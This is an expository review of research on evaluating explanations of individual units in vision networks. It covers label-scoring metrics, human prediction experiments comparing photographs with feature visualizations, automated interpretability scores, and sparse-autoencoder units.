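A natural response is to show other images too. Researchers introduced top-and-random sampling, in which half the inputs are highly activating and half are random, to score labels in language models. Oikarinen and colleagues tested it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. Correlation passes both tests with uniform sampling but fails with top-and-random sampling.

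In the bird example, suppose the sample consists of 25 flying birds and 25 random photographs. "Bird" and "bird in flight" give different predictions only for perched birds, which appear in one photograph in a thousand. The chance that at least one of the 25 random photographs shows a perched bird is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. In all other samples, both labels have a correlation of 1 with the unit's responses. This is close to the result of the paper's simulation, where extra labels lowered the top-and-random correlation 2.7% of the time for ideal units with concepts in 0.1% of inputs.

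Including random images rules out some bad labels. "Photograph" would fail, and so would "outdoors", because the random half of the sample would contain many outdoor scenes that leave the unit inactive. A label that is much too broad for the unit can still pass if it is rare in the collection as a whole.

Oversampling strong activations can be fine if the score corrects for it. Oikarinen and colleagues later oversampled them too, but weighted each image to offset how much more or less often they had drawn it than they would have with uniform sampling. The weights remove the bias on average, but a sample that happens to contain no perched birds still provides no evidence against "bird".

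### Units whose function is known

Both tests compare a correct label with a damaged copy of that label. In practice, researchers have to choose between different labels. A score could pass both tests and still rank those labels badly, so Oikarinen and colleagues ran a second evaluation on units whose function they knew, such as the output units of a classifier.

They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and sorted the pairs from highest to lowest. A good score should put the correct pairs at the top. They measured this with AUPRC, this time applied to the list of pairs, so 1 means every correct pair came above every incorrect one and random guessing gives a value near 0. The evaluation covered more than a million pairs, according to the project page by Oikarinen and colleagues.

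Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored highest at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU at 0.814. Recall scored 0.672. Correlation with top-and-random sampling scored only 0.661, so the choice of sample lowered its score by more than 0.2.

The average for recall combines two very different results. With 1,000 ImageNet classes as both units and candidate labels, recall scored 0.999, and most other metrics did just as well. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories that each contain several classes, and recall fell to 0.083 while correlation stayed at 0.940. None of the original 1,000 labels included another, the way "animal" includes "dog". With the broader categories added, a unit for a single class could get as high a recall for the category containing it as for its own name.

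Recall can be enough when a researcher chooses from a list of labels that don't overlap. Programs that write free text aren't restricted to such a list, so they can write a label as broad as "animal".

In the same setting with 1,400 units, Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the true class labels with a vision-language model's estimates. Correlation then scored 0.703 and recall 0.576, a smaller gap than with the true labels. The better formula still helped when the concept vector was imperfect, but less.

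Scores that use the actual activations did somewhat better overall than those that need a cutoff. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because a cutoff discards information and because it is hard to find one that suits every unit.

### How much weight the tests can bear

Randomly damaged labels are an artificial substitute for vague ones, since real broad categories aren't random collections of images. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by replacing the random additions with the smallest broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Recall still fell for none of the units, and correlation fell for 99.6% of them. They call the results "essentially identical". The same scores do pass, but some percentages changed considerably, and the result for AUC rose from 17% to 52%. A similar check that replaced random deletions with real subcategories lowered the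 result for recall from 96% to 93%. Neither check recreates the black cat case, where the narrower category fills the top of the ranking.

The five passing scores also differ more than the averages suggest. For the output units of a network trained to recognise places, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing, and AUPRC fell for 84%. The project page describes passing as a fall at least 90% of the time in each setting. By that stricter rule, only correlation and cosine similarity would pass on the real units. IoU and F1 also had an advantage for hidden units, because the researchers chose the starting label to maximise IoU.

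Cosine similarity shows that passing both tests isn't enough. In one setting, Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation. The next layer of a network can cancel this shift, so it carries no information about what a unit responds to. Every other score stayed exactly the same, but cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 at ranking labels, according to their table (their text gives 99% and 1%). Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so it matches a unit with a high average activation to labels that are true of almost everything, which is why they recommend correlation instead.

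They describe the tests only as necessary conditions. They also warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden units, so the ranking from the second evaluation is less certain than the failures in the first. The case against recall follows from its formula, so it doesn't depend on that ranking.

A good formula can't make up for missing images either. If every dog in the probing dataset wore a buckled collar, and no image without a dog contained a buckled strap, "dog" and "buckled strap" would have identical concept vectors and so receive the same scores throughout the framework.

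No human raters took part in either evaluation. Most of the concept labels came from annotated datasets, and the rest came from a vision-language model. Recall therefore failed on a blind task. This doesn't show that raters are unbiased, because the analysis doesn't measure how people judge images.

Raters' mistakes could matter more once the task also includes images that don't activate the unit. Raters have to look for birds in those images to find out whether a label like "bird" is too broad. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept and raters wrongly report it in 1% of the others, they produce about 500 false reports, ten times the number of images that show it.

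## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response from pictures

Experimenters can use a two-alternative forced choice, a standard task in psychophysics (the branch of psychology that measures perception), to test whether people can predict how a unit will respond to new images. Rating a label does not require such a prediction. The participant studies reference images for a unit, then sees two new images, called query images, and picks the one they expect to activate the unit more. The network's activations determine the correct answer, and guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

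The task involves no text label. Participants may think "dog" or "something stripy", or they may match the pictures by how they look. Their scores measure how much people can learn about a unit from the kind of images that raters see when they judge a label.

### Photographs against feature visualizations

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict the activations of units in a network. They used channels of Inception V1, an image classifier, and made the visualizations with Olah and colleagues' method. As a simple baseline, they also showed people the photographs that activated each channel most.

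On each trial, the participant saw nine reference images with very high activations on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other, with two query photographs in between. Participants chose a photograph by clicking a number from 1 to 3 beside it to show their confidence, and then learned the right answer. They could take as long as they liked.

In Experiment I, ten people familiar with this kind of network each judged 45 units under three conditions: with feature visualizations, with photographs and with no reference images. They were close to chance without references, 82% correct with visualizations and 92% correct with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualizations, and they said they were very confident much more often.

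Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 units. Borowski and colleagues told the lay participants that they would see the "favorite images" of a computer program. The researchers also varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included images that activated the unit only weakly.

| Reference images | Correct with photographs | Correct with visualizations |
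|---|---|---|
| Experiment I: nine high, nine low | 92% | 82% |
| Experiment II: nine high, nine low | 91% | 72% |
| Experiment II: one high | 73% | 64% |

Photographs were more helpful than visualizations in every arrangement. Showing more images or including low-activation ones improved the scores, especially for photographs. Experts did not do detectably better than lay participants. The score for visualizations fell by ten points between the two experiments even though the images were arranged the same way, so the exact figure depends a good deal on the sample of people and units.

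Published visualizations are often hand-picked, which could make the method look better than it is. To check for this, Borowski and colleagues included nine units, among the 45 in Experiment I, that either they or Olah and colleagues had selected as easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone.

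One objection to the comparison is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that advocates of visualizations claim these images show this more precisely because they aren't limited to existing pictures. This is a good reply if the aim is to choose a practical tool. But participants may have matched the photographs to the query images by colour and scene without working out what the unit detects. In interviews, they mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects among their cues.

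The visualizations also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early, at the activation of a typical top photograph, the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful. The visualizations that people find informative therefore activate the unit more strongly than any photograph in the collection does.

### Why high scores came from easy pairs

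Borowski and colleagues designed the task to give participants a good chance of success. For each unit in Experiment I, they took the strongly activating query image from about the top 0.2% of 50,000 photographs and the weakly activating one from the 20 photographs with the lowest activations, so more than 99% of the photographs could never appear as a query image for that unit. The researchers acknowledge that people might do worse with less extreme images.

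For the invented unit that responds to buckled straps, the reference images would show dogs in collars, and the strongly activating query image would probably show another dog in a collar. A participant who thought the unit detected dogs would correctly choose that image. A choice between a retriever without a collar and a leather handbag would reveal the mistake, but the task would almost never offer that pair. A score of 92% is therefore compatible with a wrong idea of the unit, for much the same reason that a wrong label can have perfect recall on the top-activating images.

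Participants could succeed without knowing what activated the unit. Some said that if they could recognise the low-activation photograph, they chose the other one. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the lowest-ranked photographs were those that pushed the unit furthest below zero. What these photographs have in common may be something that suppresses the unit. Later layers receive zero for all of these negative values, so a participant could score well by using information that has no effect on the rest of the network.

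Results also varied between units. People found units easy when the references showed clear object parts or shapes, and harder when the references were diverse or the important detail was very small. For one unit, only four of ten participants were right with visualizations, but nine were right with photographs. For another, the reverse was true. With ten answers per unit these figures are noisy, but they suggest that the kind of picture that works better on average doesn't work better for every unit.

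### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had claimed that feature visualizations have a special advantage because optimisation separates what causes a unit's activation from what merely appears alongside it. For example, a photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog's face, so photographs alone may not show which of the two activates the unit, while a synthetic image could contain only the eye.

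Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with a different pair of query images. They took one photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy, and where the activation stayed as high as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. If people know what causes the unit to activate, they should be able to tell which square covers the part of the picture that the activation depends on most.

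The experiment covered 18 units of Inception V1 and more than 12,000 trials, with 323 crowd workers and two experts, who were the paper's first two authors. Each worker saw only one kind of reference:

- nine feature visualizations
- nine top-activating photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four visualizations
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
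- no reference images.

Workers who saw reference images had to get all four practice trials in a block right before they could start. The researchers kept results from 50 workers per condition, all of whom had passed checks on attention and effort. They also calculated how well a person would do by following simple rules without reference images.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% |
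| Photographs, mixed or blurred references | 66–67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the less varied part of the picture | 63% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, and visualizations had no significant advantage over the others. The two best rules came within about four points of people who had studied nine reference images. Two other rules, based on the centre of the picture and on where people tend to look, did less well. For the rule about the main object, three of the authors each judged which object that was, and their scores were averaged. A majority vote among the three would have raised the rule's score to 70%, higher than the workers' average with any references, but the comparison is uneven because the vote pools three people's judgments.

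This task is harder than Borowski and colleagues' for several reasons. Both query images come from the same photograph, so recognising its subject or general style doesn't help. Participants have to know which part of the photograph matters and compare how much of it each square hides. The difference in activation between the copies was also sometimes small, and people tended to do better when it was larger. A square of fixed size can't fit every feature, so even someone who understands what a unit responds to could have trouble predicting some answers.

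But the task can reveal mistakes that the easier one misses. For the strap unit, the two copies might show the same spaniel, one with its collar covered and the other with its face covered. A participant who thought the unit responded to dogs would probably expect covering the face to reduce the activation more, and so choose the wrong copy.

Low effort probably doesn't explain the modest scores, because the two experts who had designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers. The similar scores suggest that either the pictures lacked some of the necessary information or even careful people can't extract it. The blurred photographs make the first explanation a little less convincing, since they showed roughly where the important feature was and still didn't help more than ordinary photographs. However, the clear patch was as large as the covering square, so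 it could easily contain both a collar and a chin.

Participants also often disagreed with each other. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and no comparison between groups exceeded about 0.40. People who saw visualizations were relatively inconsistent even among themselves. The researchers suggest that familiarity makes natural images easier to use consistently.

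### A visualization that looks more natural

The studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested only Olah and colleagues' visualization method, on one fairly old network. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) argue that this method fails on larger modern networks and that a better one can help people. On such networks, Olah and colleagues' method produces images with far more fine, noisy detail than photographs have.

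Their alternative, MACO, relies on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore sets all the magnitudes to their average over a collection of photographs and optimises only the phases:

image = F⁻¹(*r* · e^(*iφ*))

Here *r* is the fixed set of magnitudes, *φ* is the set of phases, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves into a picture. The program adjusts *φ* to raise the unit's activation. It can also make a mask that fades out the parts of the picture that mattered least during the optimisation.

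Fel and colleagues tested the method with a version of the occlusion task. They recruited 191 participants online and gave each 57 trials, one for each combination of 19 classes and three networks. The networks were VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT, which has a newer architecture, the transformer. Participants saw MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, visualizations made with Olah and colleagues' method, or no references.

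The analysis included 174 participants. MACO without the mask made the odds of a correct answer about 2.5 times as high as they were with no references, and MACO with the mask made them about twice as high. A 2.5-fold increase in the odds would raise a person's accuracy from 60% to about 79%. Both versions did significantly better than Olah and colleagues' method, which was not significantly better than no references. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

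This is good evidence that the choice of visualization method matters, and that the earlier negative results don't apply to every synthetic image. It is weaker evidence that people can understand an unfamiliar unit, because every unit came from the output layer and stood for a class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. If the visualization looks like a peacock, the participant can choose the copy in which more of the peacock is visible. A unit in a hidden layer may have no familiar name. The study also didn't test photographs as references, so it can't show whether MACO would beat that baseline, which did so well in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

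In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues followed the earlier design and placed one square where the activation stayed highest. The square often landed on the background, and participants with no reference images were right 83% of the time. Without that control group, 83% might have looked like a sign that people understood the units. In the main study, the researchers therefore put this square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

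Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation, because a visualization may have to look unlike a photograph to show that a network relies on some odd feature. When they removed the mask, cropping and added noise from their method on one network, the targeted output rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images looked less like photographs. The images made with those steps were more plausible but further from what activated the unit most.

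### How a network processes the two kinds of image

A visualization can activate the right unit in a different way from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Don't trust your eyes* by comparing the activity that visualizations and photographs produce throughout Inception V1. They used visualizations of the output units, whose classes are known.

The researchers reasoned that two photographs of cats should activate similar units as the network processes them, because they share features such as paws. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should activate many of the same units. For each layer, the researchers ranked the units by activation and measured how closely the rankings for two images matched. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0.

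In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class was close to 0, meaning that a cat visualization resembled a cat photograph about as much as a pizza photograph did. The similarity rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level details, but they think it should match them in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts. They conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

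The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion if "explain" includes helping a person predict activations. A simple drawing of a peacock may activate the early layers quite differently from a photograph, and a person could still learn from it that the output unit responds to peacocks. The measurement is stronger evidence against the idea that a visualization shows the features through which a photograph activates the unit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that photographs would pass the check by definition, but they also describe it as a necessary condition, so passing doesn't make an explanation trustworthy.

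Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changes. Similar changes can make top-activating photographs misleading. They present this mainly as proof that a visualization can fail to show how a unit ordinarily behaves, and they advise outside auditors not to rely on visualizations of a model someone else trained.

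### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

The paper also gives a mathematical argument that applies to networks nobody has tampered with. Suppose *f* gives a unit's activation for every possible image. At best, feature visualization finds the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the activations themselves, *f*min and *f*max. A person then needs a rule for using these to make a prediction about a new image.

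The crudest rule is to always predict the midpoint, (*f*min + *f*max)/2. Every activation lies within the range, so this prediction is never wrong by more than half the range, (*f*max − *f*min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error if we know only that *f* is a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is a unit with exactly the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

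The proof uses two units that have the same extremes but differ in between. In an example where images vary along a single line from 0 to 1, unit A has an activation of 0 until the middle and then climbs steadily to 1. Unit B starts climbing at once, reaches 1 in the middle and stays there. Both have their lowest activation at the start of the line and their highest at the end, so a person could see the same visualization for both. At the middle, A's activation is 0 and B's is 1. A prediction of 0.5 there is off by 0.5 for both units, and any other prediction is off by more for one of them.

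The same two units show that a visualization can't guarantee even the much easier prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value. Knowing that the activation only rises along the line doesn't help, because that is true of both units. Geirhos and colleagues found full guarantees only for extremely simple functions, such as a constant function or a straight line with a single input. Knowing a strict limit on how quickly the activation changes between similar images can also help.

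They say the argument also applies to top-activating photographs, since two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still differ, even near those points. Photographs are therefore not a safe basis for predicting the rest of a unit's range, even though people scored better with them in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

The theorem is compatible with those experiments, in which people predicted activations well above chance, because it concerns what a visualization can guarantee when we know almost nothing else about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues explain that no one could prove that prediction always fails, because a person might happen to pick the function that the unit really computes. The experiments measured average success on particular units of a trained network, mostly with query images from the two ends of the activation range. People also know a lot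 about photographs, and they can reasonably expect a unit that responds to one peacock to respond to another. Under the theorem, they can still be right most of the time, but they can't tell from the visualization alone when they are wrong.

The practical advice in *Don't trust your eyes* is consistent with this. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualizations for exploring a network, together with other methods such as looking at photographs, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

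### Confidence and accuracy

A label is misleadingly plausible only if people feel they understand the unit when they don't. The forced-choice experiments provide some evidence that this happens, but less than the modest scores might suggest.

In Borowski and colleagues' laboratory experiment, confidence mostly tracked accuracy. Participants were more accurate with photographs, and they were also more confident with them when they answered correctly. They learned the right answer after every trial, so they could correct any overconfidence.

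Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that experiment online to check that crowd workers would give sensible answers, and their results are the closest case to misplaced confidence. Each of 260 workers saw either photographs or visualizations. Workers were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with visualizations. Laboratory participants had been right 82% of the time with visualizations, yet the workers who saw visualizations seemed more confident and answered faster. Part of the difference in confidence may come from how people use a three-point scale. The laboratory participants saw both kinds of image and may have felt unsure about visualizations by comparison, whereas each worker saw only one kind.

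Some people, by contrast, predicted well without feeling that they understood. Before Experiment I, participants rated how intuitive the visualizations of three units were as explanations of the photographs that activated them, on a slider from −100 to +100. The units came from the set chosen for being easy to interpret, but the ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral. In Experiment II, participants rated the visualizations before and after the main task, and the average rating rose significantly for only one of the three units. Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the visualizations was more reliable, and a few found the images exhausting to interpret. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they don't know how the participants did it.

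Scores below chance are better evidence of a wrong belief than scores near 50%, which a person with no idea would get by guessing. In the occlusion experiment, people scored clearly below chance on one of the 18 units. They may have agreed on the wrong part of the picture, perhaps because they expected the main object to matter. Fel and colleagues excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance. Some of these people may have misunderstood the question and picked the copy with the important part hidden. But a picture that consistently misled someone would also lead to a score below chance, so the exclusion could have removed some people who were misled by the pictures.

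Researchers who use visualizations may have been more overconfident than the participants. When participants predicted how covering a patch of an image would affect a unit's response, synthetic images helped them no more than photographs did. Zimmermann and colleagues describe this result as contrary to a widespread intuition in the field, and Olah and colleagues had written that optimisation isolates the causes of a unit's behaviour. However, nobody had asked these researchers to make predictions and rate their confidence beforehand, so their overconfidence is inferred from what they wrote.

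## Prediction experiments across models and kinds of unit

Most of the earlier forced-choice experiments used a single network, Inception V1, and took their query images from the two ends of each unit's activation range. Later researchers tested other networks, photographs that produced less extreme activations, and units that a second network had learned. They also built a program that does the task in place of human participants.

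### Nine networks, and photographs below the top

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image classifiers to test whether larger networks or larger training sets make single units easier to understand. The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million images instead of the usual one million or so.

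The researchers randomly selected 84 units from each network and gave crowd workers the usual task, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. Thirty different people judged each unit. The dataset covers 767 units and contains more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks when they had photographs as references. Most differences between networks were not significant, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (Inception V1). Photographs helped more than feature visualizations in every network where the researchers tested both, so Borowski and colleagues' result extends beyond Inception V1.

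In this version of the task, the strongly activating query image came from the 200 photographs, out of about 1.28 million, that activated the unit most (the top 0.02%). Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the networks with the same reference images but less extreme query images, taken from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with photographs fell steeply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower percentiles. Accuracy with visualizations was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Units that people predicted well in the easy task were not necessarily predictable in the harder ones.

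This is the most direct evidence from picture experiments that understanding gained from the top images doesn't extend far down the activation range. The test could still underestimate participants' understanding of some units, for the same reason as with the perfect bus detector. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training photographs, but nearly 13,000 photographs lie above a unit's 99th percentile of activation, so a participant who correctly thought "peacock" might have to choose between two pictures without peacocks.

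Zimmermann and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the reference and query images might come from separate clusters of activations with different causes. They plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the highest activations. This makes the objection less likely for units that respond to something common, but a concept found in one image out of a thousand would barely show in such a plot. The drop is therefore good evidence that people couldn't predict intermediate activations, but weaker evidence that they had misunderstood what causes the highest ones.

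The experiment also recorded workers' confidence in their answers. When workers saw photographs, their confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks. When they saw visualizations, this was true for at most two networks, even though they learned the right answer after every trial.

### Right answers without the right pictures

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported answering by elimination, picking the query image that didn't resemble the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much elimination helps. In trials for two of the nine networks, they kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about what activates it.

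If participants had relied only on the strongly activating images, they should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

The different baselines matter when researchers compare networks. In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the baselines reverses the order, with ResNet-50 at 23 points and ViT-B/32 at about 26. This correction is rough, because people with useful references may rely less on elimination. Even so, a three-point gap between two networks means little, because the task alone can produce a larger one.

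### A program that takes the test

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would need more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. Its Machine Interpretability Score relies on DreamSim, a model tuned to match human judgments of how similar two images look.

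For each query image *q*, the program calculates the average similarity *s* to the nine strongly activating references, *E*⁺, and to the nine weakly activating ones, *E*⁻. The difference measures how much better the query fits the strong set:

*d*(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

The program then compares this difference for the two query images and converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly:

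*p* = σ(*k* × [*d*(*q*⁺) − *d*(*q*⁻)])

Here *q*⁺ is the query image that activates the unit more, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and *k* is a constant that sets how sharply the probability *p* changes. If both query images fit the strong set equally well, *p* is 0.5. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials with different images. The researchers fitted only *k* to human data, using 5% of the units that people had judged.

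The score closely tracks human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98 for averages over whole networks and 0.80 for single units. The researchers estimated that no measure could do much better than 0.82 for single units, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy.

The researchers also tested the score on units that nobody had yet judged. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the human experiment with 236 participants. The high-scoring units had an average score of 0.99, and the low-scoring ones averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. People's accuracy came close to these predictions, and the correlation between score and accuracy across individual units was 0.85.

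The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Much of the difference between networks came from how many nearly unpredictable units each contained.

The program solves the task by comparing how pictures look, and its only information about a unit is which pictures lie at the two ends of the unit's range. Because its scores closely match people's, people don't need richer strategies to score as they do, though they may use them. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units depended on colour and pictures of one colour look alike.

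A high score therefore means that a unit's top images resemble each other and differ from its bottom images. Raters would probably find a label for such a set convincing, so this visual coherence measures plausibility. The experiment tests faithfulness only if the query images also come from the rest of the unit's activation range.

The same limit applies to *AutoPsych*, a program that Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) presented in a conference poster. It uses similarity models such as DreamSim for an odd-one-out task that measures how consistent a unit's top-activating inputs look. A second version compares a whole set of units and estimates how many distinct concepts they cover. This addition is useful because a thousand units could each have very consistent top images but all respond to the same concept, such as sky. The poster's abstract describes both measures but reports no scores.

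### Learned directions instead of single channels

All the human scores for the nine networks are for units defined by the network's architecture, such as channels, but a network may not organise its information by these units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. If so, that would explain why many units are polysemantic, and researchers would do better to look for the directions.

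A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for such directions. It takes the activations of one layer, turns them into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the original activations from that list. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the two steps as

*z* = σ(*W*enc(*e* − *b*) + *b*enc)

*ê* = *W*dec *z* + *b*

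The list *e* holds the layer's activations, *z* is the longer list, and *ê* is the reconstruction. The step σ produces the zeros, for example by keeping only the largest few numbers. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to bring *ê* close to *e* while keeping most of *z* at zero. Each entry in *z* is a new unit with its own activation for every input, and the matching column of *W*dec is its direction.

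Each new unit is meant to respond to one thing, but training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active units. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that people will be able to understand the units.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether learned directions are easier for people to interpret than single neurons. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants in three online experiments, using 80 units from each of two older networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each participant saw only neurons or only learned directions and completed 40 trials of the forced-choice task.

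The researchers learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, a simpler technique than a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a table of activations as a sum of recurring patterns, with no negative amounts. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, broke the layer's activity on those images into ten patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest. They then reranked the images by how strongly each matched that pattern.

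People recognised the common element more reliably for learned directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. It remained when Colin and colleagues controlled for a flaw they had identified in the older task, which let participants use the general meaning of the pictures. ResNet50 came out as easier to understand than VGG16 only when the test used learned directions. Its directions were spread over more neurons, which suggests that its single neurons respond to a greater mix of features and that tests on neurons had underestimated how easy the network is to understand.

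This result is partly due to the method. If a neuron responds to both dogs and car wheels, its top images mix the two, while the learned direction might pick out only the dogs, which makes the task easier for participants. The technique is designed to do this, but a good label for the direction doesn't explain the neuron's response to wheels.

Results for sparse autoencoders are more mixed on the Machine Interpretability Score. In one GoogLeNet layer, the original units already averaged 0.91, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel saw no strong benefit from the autoencoder's units. In a ResNet-50 layer where the original units scored 0.85, an autoencoder with ten times as many units scored 0.92. Autoencoders may help most where the original units are hard to interpret.

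### Pointing to a feature and naming it

In the main experiment of *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice so that participants could no longer succeed by elimination. They studied six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for adaptation to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text.

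The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's final representation. For each of 559 photographs from different categories, they selected the three units that mattered most to the network's prediction, which gave 545 to 1,305 different units per network. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

Participants saw a feature visualization, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps that marked where the unit responded in each photograph. In one task they clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new photograph. The researchers compared the click with a heatmap for that photograph and rescaled the result so that 50 was chance and 100 was perfect.

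In the other task, participants described the unit in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP then scored how well each description matched the most important patches of the nine top photographs; chance level was 0.19. Colin and colleagues call this score plausibility. The name is accurate because the score compares the description with the same pictures the participant used to write it. A language model also scored how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

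| Network | Clicks (50 = chance) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse on clicks, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Image classification accuracy didn't predict these scores. Networks whose units responded to small, confined regions did better, probably because their heatmaps gave people something definite to look for. These correlations are fragile because they are based on only six networks.

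People were most confident about DINOv2's units, yet descriptions of those units agreed least and clicks were least accurate. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. The evidence is suggestive, but the confidence averages differ by only 0.3 on a five-point scale, and the ratings came from the people who wrote descriptions, not from those who clicked.

Like the occlusion task, the clicking task can show that a participant has mistaken the strap unit for a dog detector. But it assumes that the unit responds somewhere in the photograph. Participants never predict whether the unit will respond, so they cannot make the error of predicting a response to a dog without a collar.

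### A predictable unit and a good label

None of the forced-choice or clicking tasks involves a label, so they test only whether a person can learn from examples when a unit will respond. Rating studies combine this with a separate question, whether a particular piece of text describes that behaviour, even though the answer to either question can be yes when the other is no.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of predictable units with bad labels, both from sparse autoencoders for language models. One unit's existing label was about instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another unit was labelled "third-person singular verbs", although it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A person who saw a few of those titles could probably have predicted the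 unit well. These cases were picked to show off the paper's own labelling program, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The opposite case is harder to notice. A unit's top nine images might all show lighthouses, even though the unit also responds moderately to chimneys, wine bottles and striped shirts. The explanation "lighthouse" would get excellent ratings, and participants would start to guess only when the query images came from below the unit's top activations. Some of the ResNet-50 units that people predicted well in the easy task but badly at the 95th percentile may be like this.

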